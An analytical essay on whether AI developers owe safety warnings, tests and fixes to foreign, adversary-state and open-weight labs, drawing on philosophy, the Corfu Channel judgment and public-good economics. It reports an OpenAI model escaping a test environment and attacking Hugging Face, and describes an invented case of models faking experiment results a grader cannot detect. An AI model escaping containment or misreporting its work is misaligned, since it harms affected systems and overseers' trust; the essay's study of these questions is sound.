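# Whether AI developers' duties to share safety findings extend to foreign, adversary-state and open-weight developers

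## Which developers are in question, and what would they be told?

AI developers sometimes learn things that other developers need to know to avoid causing serious harm. A company may find that a common training method makes models deceptive, or that a short piece of text switches off a model's refusals, and it may also work out a remedy. The ethical and governance question is whether the company then has to tell anyone, and whom. This is easier to answer for large firms in the same country, under the same courts, than for a ten-person startup, a company that publishes its models for anyone to run, or a laboratory in an adversary state. An adversary state is one that the developer's own government treats as a strategic opponent, which for US developers mostly means China.

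The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued by a group of governments in November 2026 and available on Government.nl, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of AI alone. That leaves open who owes information to whom, and the risks extend well beyond the members of the bodies through which developers now exchange findings.

### Frontier developers and open weights

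A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, a level that rises as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by large US developers, says in *Our mission* that a general-purpose model is a frontier model if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A developer whose best model trails the leaders by six months can still qualify, because its model only has to beat models that have been in wide use for at least a year. The definition sets no condition on the developer's nationality or on how it releases the model.

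A developer's ability to act on a safety warning depends heavily on how it releases its models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. Most leading US developers keep the files for their best models on servers they control and sell access. An open-weight developer publishes the file, though not necessarily the training data and code that full open source would include. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, train it further, remove its refusals and share the altered copy, and nobody can recall it. After a warning, a company with a closed model can correct the version it serves, but an open-weight developer can correct its next release and urge people to upgrade while copies of the old one keep running.

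Those copies may be running almost anywhere. In July 2026 an unknown attacker broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that the company first turned to closed US models for help, but their safeguards blocked the analysis it needed. It switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and repelled the attack. A week later OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was one of its models, which had escaped a test environment. A hidden fault in GLM 5.2 would have affected Hugging Face as well as Z.ai, so withholding a warning from a Chinese laboratory can also leave its users abroad unprotected.

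### Four kinds of finding

A safety-critical finding is knowledge relevant to preventing severe harm from AI. There are four kinds, which differ in what they let a recipient do.

A hazard warning identifies a danger and when it appears, but does not explain how to fix it. It can be a paragraph long and takes little effort to send. It reveals little technique, although an ill-intentioned reader can learn from it where to look.

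A test, such as a set of tasks with a scoring rule, shows whether a particular model has the fault. Tests are especially useful between parties who distrust each other, because the recipient can check its own model rather than take the sender's word. Tests also carry risks. A careless developer can train a model to pass the test without fixing the fault, and a test for knowledge of biological weapons is itself a collection of dangerous questions.

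A safeguard method is a technique that reduces the danger, such as a change to the training data or the training process. It is usually the most useful thing to receive, but also the hardest to share without helping the recipient in other ways, since a technique that makes a model more dependable may also make it more capable.

An incident report describes what a model did, under what conditions, and how people noticed. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face is an example. Such reports document dangers that had only been conjectured, and they can expose the sender to embarrassment or lawsuits.

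The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting narrowly, as a formal notice to a government authority after a defined event, usually because a law or order requires it. It describes information sharing as continuous, two-way and dependent on trust. The Forum's staff worry that the two can interfere with each other. They argue that companies will share less if joining an exchange triggers a legal duty to report.

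### Where findings travel now

Open publication is the widest form of sharing, because a paper or blog post can reach any developer in any country. However, a small team with no safety staff may never see it. Authors also cannot choose their readers, so some findings are never published. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes the Forum's plans to pass on tools that would help the wider field but are "too sensitive to release publicly".

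The Forum itself is a much smaller circle. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms in testimony to the US Congress in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

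- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and the people behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's capacity to act on its own.

When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Frontier Model Forum also helped to notify the researchers at rival firms who needed to know. By February 2026 its members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this exchange helped them make their systems safer, but gives no figures. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as building evaluations, strengthening defences and generating training data to close known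 safety gaps. The full agreement is not public, and a participant in an online exchange headed *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not find out how, or whether, the members would enforce it. The same writer still saw promise in private channels, because a company's lawyers may let it send other laboratories research that they would not let it publish.

These categories fit attacks better than faults in training. The Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are mostly things an outsider does to a model. The broader wording about flaws that compromise "intended functionality" could be interpreted to cover a model that misbehaves because of how its maker trained it. Safeguard methods have no category of their own, though members have evidently shared some.

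No Chinese or European company belongs to the Forum, and neither does any developer that works mainly with open weights. Meta, which began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, comes closest. The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* exclude no one by country. A member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge the risks, disclose how it assesses them, have review processes that can delay or suspend a release, support outside safety research, and commit to at least three years of financial support. The Forum intends to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", but has not named them. Members may be treating Chinese laboratories as a threat to share information about. A page of business advice, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays press reports from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google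 were using the channel to detect Chinese distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The page is a weak source, but such use would fit the agreement's category of threats.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more recent and has a different purpose. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). The companies agreed to set up four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) and keep them from hacking into systems. An internal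 team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor will assess it, and a committee of the board will oversee everyone involved. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on standards and best practices.

The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length, including its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". In the quoted terms, a company's findings go to its own staff, auditor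 and board. The signatories could exchange warnings at the regular meetings, but they did not promise to do so. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the document as a step towards self-regulation but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Forum and signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft belong only to the Forum, and xAI and Nvidia signed only the accord. All eight companies are American. No startups and no European or Chinese laboratories are in either group.

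Newer bodies have so far done little to change this. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, which would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). If it admits only similar companies, it will add rules for the existing group without broadening it. Smaller laboratories have also been outside a framework for government review of frontier models, which large developers accepted in August 2026 and the administration decided not to publish (Fortune, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026 with Hugging Face, IBM, Cisco and others, is more open in spirit. However, it aims to build and share open tools for cyber defence, which is narrower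 than exchanging findings about how models go wrong.

Chinese and US companies both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which develops open standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Alibaba joined in August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and Ant Group had joined by October, when the foundation had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). This shows that a shared technical body is possible, but it is only a partial precedent for sharing safety findings, because every member gains from agents that work together and none has to reveal a weakness to a competitor.

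### An invented example

The following case is invented. A US developer trains models for long tasks, such as running a week of software experiments. Like most of its competitors, it uses a training step in which an automatic grader rewards the model for finished work. Its researchers discover that, beyond a certain task length, this step teaches models to fake results by reporting experiments they never ran, and that the grader cannot detect the fabrication.

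The developer now has a warning, a test and a fix. The warning specifies the training step and the task length at which the faking begins. The test is a batch of long tasks that each contain one impossible part, which an honest model reports as an obstacle and a faulty model reports as done. The fix is a change to the training step that removes the fault. Nobody has been harmed yet, so there is no incident to report.

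Four other developers use the same step:

- **A ten-person startup** adapts models for hospitals. It has no safety staff, could not meet the Forum's criteria, and is too small for the size thresholds that some AI safety laws use.
- **A European open-weight developer** has already published a model with the fault, and thousands of organisations run copies of it.
- **A Chinese open-weight laboratory** is in the same position, with users on every continent, some of them in the United States.
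- **A laboratory working for a hostile state's military** publishes nothing. Its models write reports on which officers act, so a faked result could lead to a disaster well beyond that country. A model that no longer faked its results would also be a better military instrument.

Publication could reach all four. The developer could decide how much to publish but could not keep the military laboratory from reading what it published. The Forum and the accord include none of the four. Apart from whatever the US and Chinese governments tell each other about AI incidents, a developer that wanted to inform only the first three would probably have to contact each privately and negotiate its own terms.

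### Duty, claimant and content

Arguments about cases like this often fail to distinguish whether sharing is required, merely permitted, or forbidden by law or morality. Even if the law allows a US company to send a warning to China, the company may have no duty to send it, and the lack of a duty would not make sending it wrong. The Forum's agreement is voluntary, so it is evidence of what companies are willing to do for one another but only weak evidence of what they owe.

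The duty to share a safety finding may be owed to someone other than the party that receives it. A mechanic who finds a fault in a car's brakes tells the driver, partly for the sake of pedestrians. Likewise, the US developer might owe the warning to the Chinese laboratory, or it might owe it to the people whom that laboratory's models could harm and tell the laboratory because it can act. If the duty is owed to the laboratory, the laboratory might forfeit its claim, for instance by copying the sender's models or never sharing anything in return. Such conduct would not cancel a duty owed to the people at risk. In that case, the decision to warn the laboratory would depend on whether the warning would protect them and whether it would endanger others to whom the developer also has duties, including its fellow citizens.

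What must be shared is a separate question. With three items and four recipients, the developer faces twelve decisions, and in each it may be required, permitted or forbidden to share. Rules such as "share safety research with everyone" and "never help an adversary" each settle several of these decisions regardless of the item. One can consistently hold that the developer owes the warning to all four laboratories, may give the test to the startup and the two open-weight developers, and must keep the training change from the military laboratory.

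## Does a duty to warn stop at a national border?

If the developer in the invented example owes its warning to the other laboratories themselves, the duty must come from a relationship with them, such as a contract or a history of mutual help. A US developer usually has no such relationship with a laboratory in an adversary state, so the Chinese laboratory and the military one would have a weak claim to the warning.

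The laboratory's nationality matters much less if the developer owes the warning to the people a faulty model could hurt. If a clinic in Ohio uses the Chinese laboratory's model, a fault could hurt American patients, so even a developer that cared only about Americans would have a reason to warn the laboratory. The same reason applies more weakly to the military laboratory, since a faked report could set off a crisis that reaches American soldiers or cities.

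Some of the risk still falls only on foreigners. For example, a model sold only in China might hurt nobody outside China. Whether a US developer owes anything to the people that model would hurt depends on an older dispute in moral philosophy about what people owe to strangers and to compatriots.

### Strangers and compatriots

Cosmopolitans hold that nationality does not change how much a person's interests count. The philosopher Singer (2004) argues that people have as great an obligation to help a stranger as to help a neighbour's child. He allows that distance can matter indirectly, because a helper may be less certain that help will arrive and do any good. A developer that cannot see what a foreign laboratory does with a warning has reason to share this concern, although a careless laboratory at home raises it too.

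Singer's critics reply that people have special obligations to family, friends and fellow citizens. The usual example is a burning house from which a rescuer can save only a great public benefactor or the rescuer's own mother. William Godwin, who invented the case in the 1790s, chose the benefactor, and few people have agreed with him. However, the case involves a close personal tie, and most fellow citizens will never meet. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that the best arguments for favouring one's own apply to personal ties and only weakly, if at all, to shared nationality.

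Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that members of a group have special duties to each other if the group is valuable in itself and does not rest on injustice, and if the duties are integral to the relationships within it. In Miller's view, nations qualify partly because a shared identity helps their members pursue democracy and social justice together. Compatriots may take priority, but only for some duties. Nobody may violate a foreigner's basic rights, even to secure a large benefit for compatriots. A nation may give its own members extra weight when providing resources or protecting people from third parties, and its duty to help outsiders whom some other responsible party has failed is comparatively weak.

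People in China who use a faulty Chinese model already have a laboratory and a government responsible for their safety, so on Miller's account a US developer would have only this weak duty towards them. But even a weak duty can be enough to require a hazard warning, since sending one takes little effort. Partiality towards compatriots matters more when the message would seriously harm them, for instance by strengthening a hostile army.

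Goodin questions whether compatriots have priority in the way most people assume. Goodin takes customary law as a rough guide to settled moral judgement and finds that states must often treat foreigners better than their own citizens. A state may dam a river or tolerate factory fumes when this harms its own citizens, but not when the harm crosses a border. US law at the time capped the liability of civilian nuclear operators at $560 million, but Goodin notes that international law would not have recognised that cap against Canadian victims of pollution from the Fermi reactor in Detroit.

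This pattern is hard to explain if shared nationality strengthens every duty, because the duty not to harm compatriots would then be stricter too. An alternative view treats a nation as a mutual-benefit society whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Goodin objects that this gets the membership wrong, since foreign residents may contribute for decades without being admitted, while people born with severe disabilities may never be net contributors and still rightly belong. The Frontier Model Forum resembles a mutual-benefit society and has a similar mismatch, since Z.ai, whose open-weight model helped Hugging Face repel its attacker, is not a member.

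Goodin argues that everyone has general duties to everyone else, and that people fulfil these duties better if each person has an assigned protector. Hospitals assign patients to particular doctors for the same reason, and crowded beaches appoint lifeguards. Citizenship assigns each person a state as protector. On this account, compatriots come first only because other people have protectors of their own. If someone's protector is unable or unwilling to act, that person becomes the "residual responsibility" of all the others.

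Chinese regulators, however competent, cannot protect people from a hazard that only one foreign company knows about. Goodin argues that bystanders should normally leave a rescue to the lifeguard, since a crowd in the water may cause more drownings. But shouting to the lifeguard that someone is in trouble does not get in the way. Goodin's argument therefore gives more support to a warning than to a continuing programme of help, because a laboratory and a regulator that know of the hazard can resume their own responsibilities.

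A company might answer that Goodin is writing about states, and that a company has done its part once it has told its own government. That is reasonable if the government passes the warning on, but otherwise the people at risk are no safer.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Goodin and Miller disagree about why compatriots matter, but both hold that the duty not to harm people extends across borders more readily than the duty to aid them. A developer's silence could count as harm or as a failure to aid, depending on how the hazard arose. In the invented example, most of the industry already used the training step, so the developer did not cause the other laboratories' fault. Its silence would be a failure to aid, and Miller allows some partiality toward compatriots in giving aid.

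The case would be different if the developer had devised the training step, published it as good practice and seen others adopt it. It would then have helped to spread the hazard, and its silence would be like a manufacturer's failure to recall a product it knows is defective. Foreign users could complain that the developer had exposed them to harm, which is a more serious complaint than a failure to rescue them.

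The duty not to harm also limits what a developer may share. If it gives the military laboratory the training change and the army's systems become more dependable as a result, the developer has contributed to whatever the army does with them. The victims might be Americans, people in neighbouring countries or citizens of the army's own country, and it would be wrong to help hurt any of them. A cosmopolitan can therefore oppose sharing the training change without appealing to patriotism.

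If an adversary's officers learn from a warning that their models fake results, they may stop relying on those models. That would make their army somewhat more effective but also less likely to cause a disaster by mistake. Whether to warn them depends on which effect is larger, and moral theory alone is not enough to determine that.

### The minefield in the Corfu Channel

The International Court of Justice has dealt with a state that knew of a danger to an opponent and did not warn it. Britain and Albania had no diplomatic relations in 1946. In May, Albanian gunners fired towards two British cruisers, and Britain announced that its ships would fire back if it happened again. On 22 October, two British cruisers and two destroyers entered the North Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters that the Royal Navy had swept for mines in 1944 and checked in 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine,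 and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. The court's case summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, puts the toll at 45 dead and 42 wounded. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the channel.

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) leaves open who laid the mines. Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the judges found this unproved. By 11 votes to 5, they still held Albania responsible for the explosions because they concluded that it must have known about the mines. Albania was watching the strait closely, the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the laying would have taken at least two hours. The Court's experts tested whether lookouts would have noticed by using a blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night, and observers at a coastal monastery clearly saw and heard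 it.

Albania should have notified shipping in general of the minefield and warned the approaching warships directly. If the mines had gone down only the night before, a general notice might have been impossible in time. But a lookout reported the squadron at about 13:00, almost two hours before the first explosion, and nobody tried to warn it. The Court based these obligations on three principles:

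- "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war";
- the freedom of maritime communication;
- every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

Albania had a duty to warn the ships even though they were warships of an unfriendly power and a warning would have preserved them for possible use against Albania. This is the most useful point in the case for anyone who thinks that a developer should warn laboratories in adversary states.

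The precedent is narrower than it first appears. Albania's counsel accepted that the country would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time, so the judges did not have to defend the duty against a challenge. They also listed the three principles together, without deciding whether humanity alone would have been enough. Humanity is the only one that clearly fits an AI developer, because no shipping route is involved and the fault lies in a rival's model that the developer does not control. The principle about territory would better fit a company that knowingly hosts another developer's faulty model on its own servers.

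The case also shows how hard it can be to prove what someone knew. Because a state has exclusive control within its borders, the Court let the victim rely on circumstantial evidence. AI companies have similar control over their research records, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had known of a hazard and stayed silent.

The Court also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel in November without permission. Britain had a right to a warning, but that did not entitle it to enter Albanian waters and collect the evidence. By analogy, being owed a warning would not give a laboratory the right to inspect the sender's models.

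### The US duty to warn intended victims

US intelligence agencies have a written duty to warn that explicitly covers foreigners. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed ODNI's *Duty to Warn* (Intelligence Community Directive 191) in July 2015. The principle is several decades older, according to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015). Newsday (2024) reports that the US put more emphasis on sharing warnings after al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which killed mostly Kenyans.

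The duty applies when an agency has "credible and specific" information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person or group. The agency must then warn the intended victims or those responsible for protecting them. If it is unclear whether a threat meets the threshold, the agency should warn unless there are grounds for a waiver. The directive gives six examples of such grounds:

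- the victims or their protectors already know of the threat;
- the victims are at risk only because they are taking part in an insurgency or other armed conflict;
- there is a reasonable basis for believing that the victims are terrorists, direct supporters of terrorists, assassins, drug traffickers or people involved in violent crime;
- a warning would unduly endanger US personnel, sources, methods or operations;
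- the information came from a partner government, and a warning would unduly endanger that government's personnel, sources, methods or operations;
- there is no reasonable way to warn the victims.

The list does not include the victims' nationality or the hostility of their government. The agencies also have procedures for limiting what a warning reveals. Where possible, they prepare an unclassified passage that leaves out sources and methods, and they can deliver it anonymously if nothing else would protect US personnel or operations. One senior officer confirms that the threat is credible and specific, and another decides on any waiver. A developer could adopt much of this by describing a hazard without its technical background and by having one person judge whether the hazard is real and another decide whether to withhold the warning.

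The directive gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, and outsiders can rarely tell when an agency has chosen to stay silent. The Knight Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"* describes a lawsuit over whether agencies had warned the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi officials killed in 2018. The agencies released about 20 documents concerning the directive. Compatriots receive some extra protection under a US statute summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*. An agency that warns a US person inside the United States of a threat must also immediately tell the FBI's director and any official protector. The statute leaves the existing duty to foreigners intact, which is close to the limited partiality that Miller defends.

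### The warnings to Iran and Russia

The United States gave warnings of this kind to two adversary states before attacks in early 2024. On 3 January two suicide bombers killed at least 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman. The crowd was commemorating Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom the United States had killed with a drone in 2020. Associated Press' *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack* cites a US official who said Washington had privately warned Tehran about the group responsible, the Islamic State's affiliate in Afghanistan. The warning came more than a week before the bombing, according to Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024). It is unclear whether Iran added any security. Its state media did not acknowledge the warning, and Iran tried to blame the United States and Israel for the attack.

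The United States warned Russia on 6 or 7 March (accounts differ), about two weeks before gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. US officials told The Washington Post that the warning had named the hall as a potential target. Russia seems to have taken it seriously at first. The day after receiving it, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had stopped an attack on a Moscow synagogue, which a US official said the warning had also covered. A teenager who worked in the hall's cloakroom described stricter checks and instructions on where to take people in an emergency.

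On 19 March, however, President Vladimir Putin dismissed such warnings as "outright blackmail". The gunmen came three days later and met no significant resistance. The warning had been imprecise about timing, according to MCAC's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*. Some US officials speculated that the Russian services had relaxed when nothing happened in the days after it. According to The Kyiv Independent's *FSB chief claims US warning about terrorist attack in Russia was general*, Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB, gave a different account, saying that Russia had acted against specific people and groups but could not confirm the information at the time.

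In *On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow*, the US diplomat Brucker (2024) described the warning as one of many to Russia since September 2023 and said the United States would alert governments to terror plots "regardless of our relationship with the countries in question". The motive may not have been purely humanitarian, since, according to the Post, the threat to the hall could also have endangered Americans in Russia. The White House said the warning was not the start of any security assistance to Moscow.

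States sometimes act on warnings from rivals they distrust. Putin thanked the United States for information that helped to stop attacks in St Petersburg in 2017 and 2019. The United States has also mishandled a warning from Russia. In 2011 the FSB told US officials that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a US resident, was a follower of extremist groups. The officials decided that he was not a threat, and in 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. A US government review later found that officials had not followed up the warning adequately.

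An AI developer has an advantage over an intelligence agency because it can send a test that lets the recipient check its warning. Russia could not check the American information without seeing the secret sources behind it.

### What the precedents support in the invented example

Both precedents concern governments. A state can use its own intelligence to weigh the military consequences before it warns an opponent, while a company knows little about what a foreign army does with its models. The developer therefore has good reason to consult its government before writing to the military laboratory, but much less reason to delay a message to the startup.

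The dangers were also more specific than the one in the example. US officials could name the group and the hall, whereas the training fault has no intended victim and no date. The fault would probably not meet the directive's threshold, which also requires someone to be planning deliberate violence. The minefield is a closer parallel, because it threatened any passing ship and Albania's duty was to notify shipping in general. Even so, Albania would have been warning the potential victims, whereas the four laboratories are mainly the source of the danger to other people. The developer would be telling them because they can remove it.

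The moral arguments and the precedents together make a good case that the developer must send the hazard warning to the startup and to both open-weight laboratories. The warning takes little effort to send, the danger is serious, and the people at risk include Americans. The developer could publish a general notice and also write to each laboratory directly, just as Albania should have notified shipping in general and also warned the warships. The direct message matters most for the startup, which might miss a published notice.

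There is still a case for warning the military laboratory, though a weaker one. The directive's waiver for people at risk only through armed conflict might cover the officers who rely on the faulty reports, but it would not cover civilians in other countries who could die because of them. The military benefit to an opponent did not excuse Albania's silence. The published notice would also reach the laboratory without private dealings. The civilians would have a claim to the warning even if the government's hostility weakened the laboratory's own claim to help.

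Neither precedent supports a duty to send the training change. A message about the minefield would not have taught the Royal Navy how to lay or sweep mines, and the warning to Moscow contained no technology. Governments did pass safety technology to opponents during the Cold War, but for reasons that went beyond a duty to warn. These arguments give no reason to withhold the training change from the startup or the European laboratory, but the duty not to contribute to harm is a reason to withhold it from the military laboratory.

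## Is AI safety knowledge a global public good?

The arguments for a duty to warn do not require the developer in the invented example to send its training change abroad. Some researchers make a more ambitious argument from economics. They describe AI safety as a global public good, which means that one country can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and no country can be excluded from it. On this view, a safeguard method is like a cure for an infectious disease, and withholding it from a foreign laboratory leaves everyone worse off. However, knowing how to make a model safe is a different good from living in a world of safe models.

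### Rivalry and exclusion

Economists ask two things about a good. It is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give international examples of all four combinations:

| | Owner can exclude others | Nobody can exclude others |
|---|---|---|
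| **Rival** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A secret safeguard method is non-rival, because a second laboratory can use it without depleting it, and excludable, because its developer can withhold it. That makes it a club good, like the findings that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange. Publishing the method makes it a public good permanently. Safety knowledge therefore becomes fully public only after someone has decided to release it, so calling it a public good cannot settle whether they should release it.

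A world without AI catastrophe is neither rival nor excludable. If no model helps to start a pandemic, every country benefits, including those that did nothing to prevent one. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar distinction between the core good and the resources that help supply it. Some of those resources, such as computing power and skilled researchers, are rival and excludable. A particular model's safety is also partly a private good, since a hospital that pays for a more reliable model gets much of the benefit itself.

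Private companies tend to produce too little of anything that others can copy. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point about inventions in 1962, and *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) applies it to AI research. Secrecy lets a company earn a return on its safety work but leaves other developers' users unprotected.

### Best efforts and weakest links

Public goods also differ in how individual contributions add up. Economists had usually assumed that the total was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. If each party *i* contributes an amount *x*ᵢ, the amount *X* that everyone enjoys could follow any of these rules:

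- **Sum of efforts:** *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. Every country's cut in greenhouse gas emissions helps to limit climate change.
- **Best shot:** *X* = the largest *x*ᵢ. If one country deflects an asteroid, all are safe.
- **Weakest link:** *X* = the smallest *x*ᵢ. Polio can spread again from the last country that has it.

*Why Cooperate* (Barrett 2007) includes these examples in explaining why countries supply some global public goods more readily than others.

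AI safety combines these rules. Discovery follows the best-shot rule, because one laboratory's success can be enough for all. Protection is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a method can protect everyone only if even the least careful laboratory applies it. In the invented example, one developer has found the training change, but the danger remains as long as any other developer still trains models for long tasks in the old way.

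In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute in turn under each rule. Free-riding, or relying on other people's contributions, was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot. Someone who holds back under the weakest-link rule lowers their own benefit too, whereas under best shot they can wait for someone else to do the work. This suggests that safety research needs more outside funding than the adoption of cheap safeguards does.

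AI developers do not know how much care is enough, which makes cooperation harder. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) studied groups that had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule, where nobody could make up for one person's low contribution. A laboratory that thinks the danger is exaggerated may also see no reason to contribute.

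### Ten developers

A simple calculation shows why it matters how widely a safety method spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that none of them does is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18.3%.

| Developers' individual risks | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
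| All ten at 2% | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ | 18.3% |
| One at zero, nine at 2% | 1 − 0.98⁹ | 16.6% |
| All ten at 1% | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ | 9.6% |

If ten developers contribute about equally to the total risk, one that makes its own models perfectly safe without sharing how removes about a tenth of it. If that developer instead shares a method that halves the risk from each developer's models, and all ten apply it, the total falls by half, about five times as much.

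If every developer poses the same risk, each matters equally, so this case is closer to the sum-of-efforts rule than to the weakest-link rule. The result changes if one developer is much more careless than the rest. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% risk and one has a 10% risk, for a combined risk of 17.8%. Helping the careless developer match the others would lower the combined risk to 9.6%, slightly more than eliminating the risk from all nine others, which would lower it to 10%. This is a strong reason to share safety knowledge beyond a circle of careful firms, provided that the careless developer would use it.

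Developers use many of the same methods, data and software, so their failures may not be independent. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, highlights the concern that agents built partly from the same components could have common vulnerabilities. In the extreme case, all ten developers share one fault, which has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through all their models at once. The total risk is then 2%, not the 18.3% calculated by assuming independence. If one developer repairs its own model, the total stays at 2%, because the other nine can still fail together. If all ten make the repair, this risk disappears.

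Developers also influence each other. A minor accident at one company may make the others more careful, while a rival's early release may push them to shorten their tests. The calculation also assumes that receiving a safeguard does not lead a developer to take greater risks.

### Who describes AI safety this way

Blomquist and colleagues published the fullest analysis of AI safety as a global public good in March 2025. The 16 authors include researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two Chinese universities and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. They argue that markets will supply too little AI safety because companies bear the costs while much of the benefit goes to others. They add that countries may also free-ride, or fear that a rival will fund offensive AI while they fund safety. The authors present public-good theory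 as a way to understand these failures and do not recommend specific policies.

The paper compares AI with several older problems:

- **Climate:** No country can escape a changing climate, but poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would slow their industrialisation. The UN climate convention responded with "common but differentiated responsibilities".
- **Nuclear safety:** The Three Mile Island accident led to better safety in the United States before it contributed to international standards. National rules for AI could likewise come first.
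- **Health:** Disease surveillance in one country helps others, because infections cross borders. Even so, the world failed to distribute COVID-19 vaccines equitably.

The health comparison fits hazard warnings best because news of an outbreak is easy to send and useful wherever the disease might spread. The climate comparison fits less well because cutting emissions is expensive, while most safety findings cost little to share once they exist.

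Blomquist and colleagues also have reservations about the idea. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the leading companies and governments may escape blame for their own failures. Safety requirements may hold back poorer countries that had little part in creating the risk. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so sharing it could spread abilities that governments want to contain. Companies may invest less in safety research if they must pay for it and then give away the results. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure could allow some sharing without revealing sensitive details.

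Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have taken a firmer position. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in 2023. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, calls it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". The participants asked governments to cooperate on the science and engineering of AI safety and to keep that work separate from their competition over capabilities. The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include a researcher at Anthropic and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Some people inside rival laboratories therefore share this view,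 though their signatures do not commit either company.

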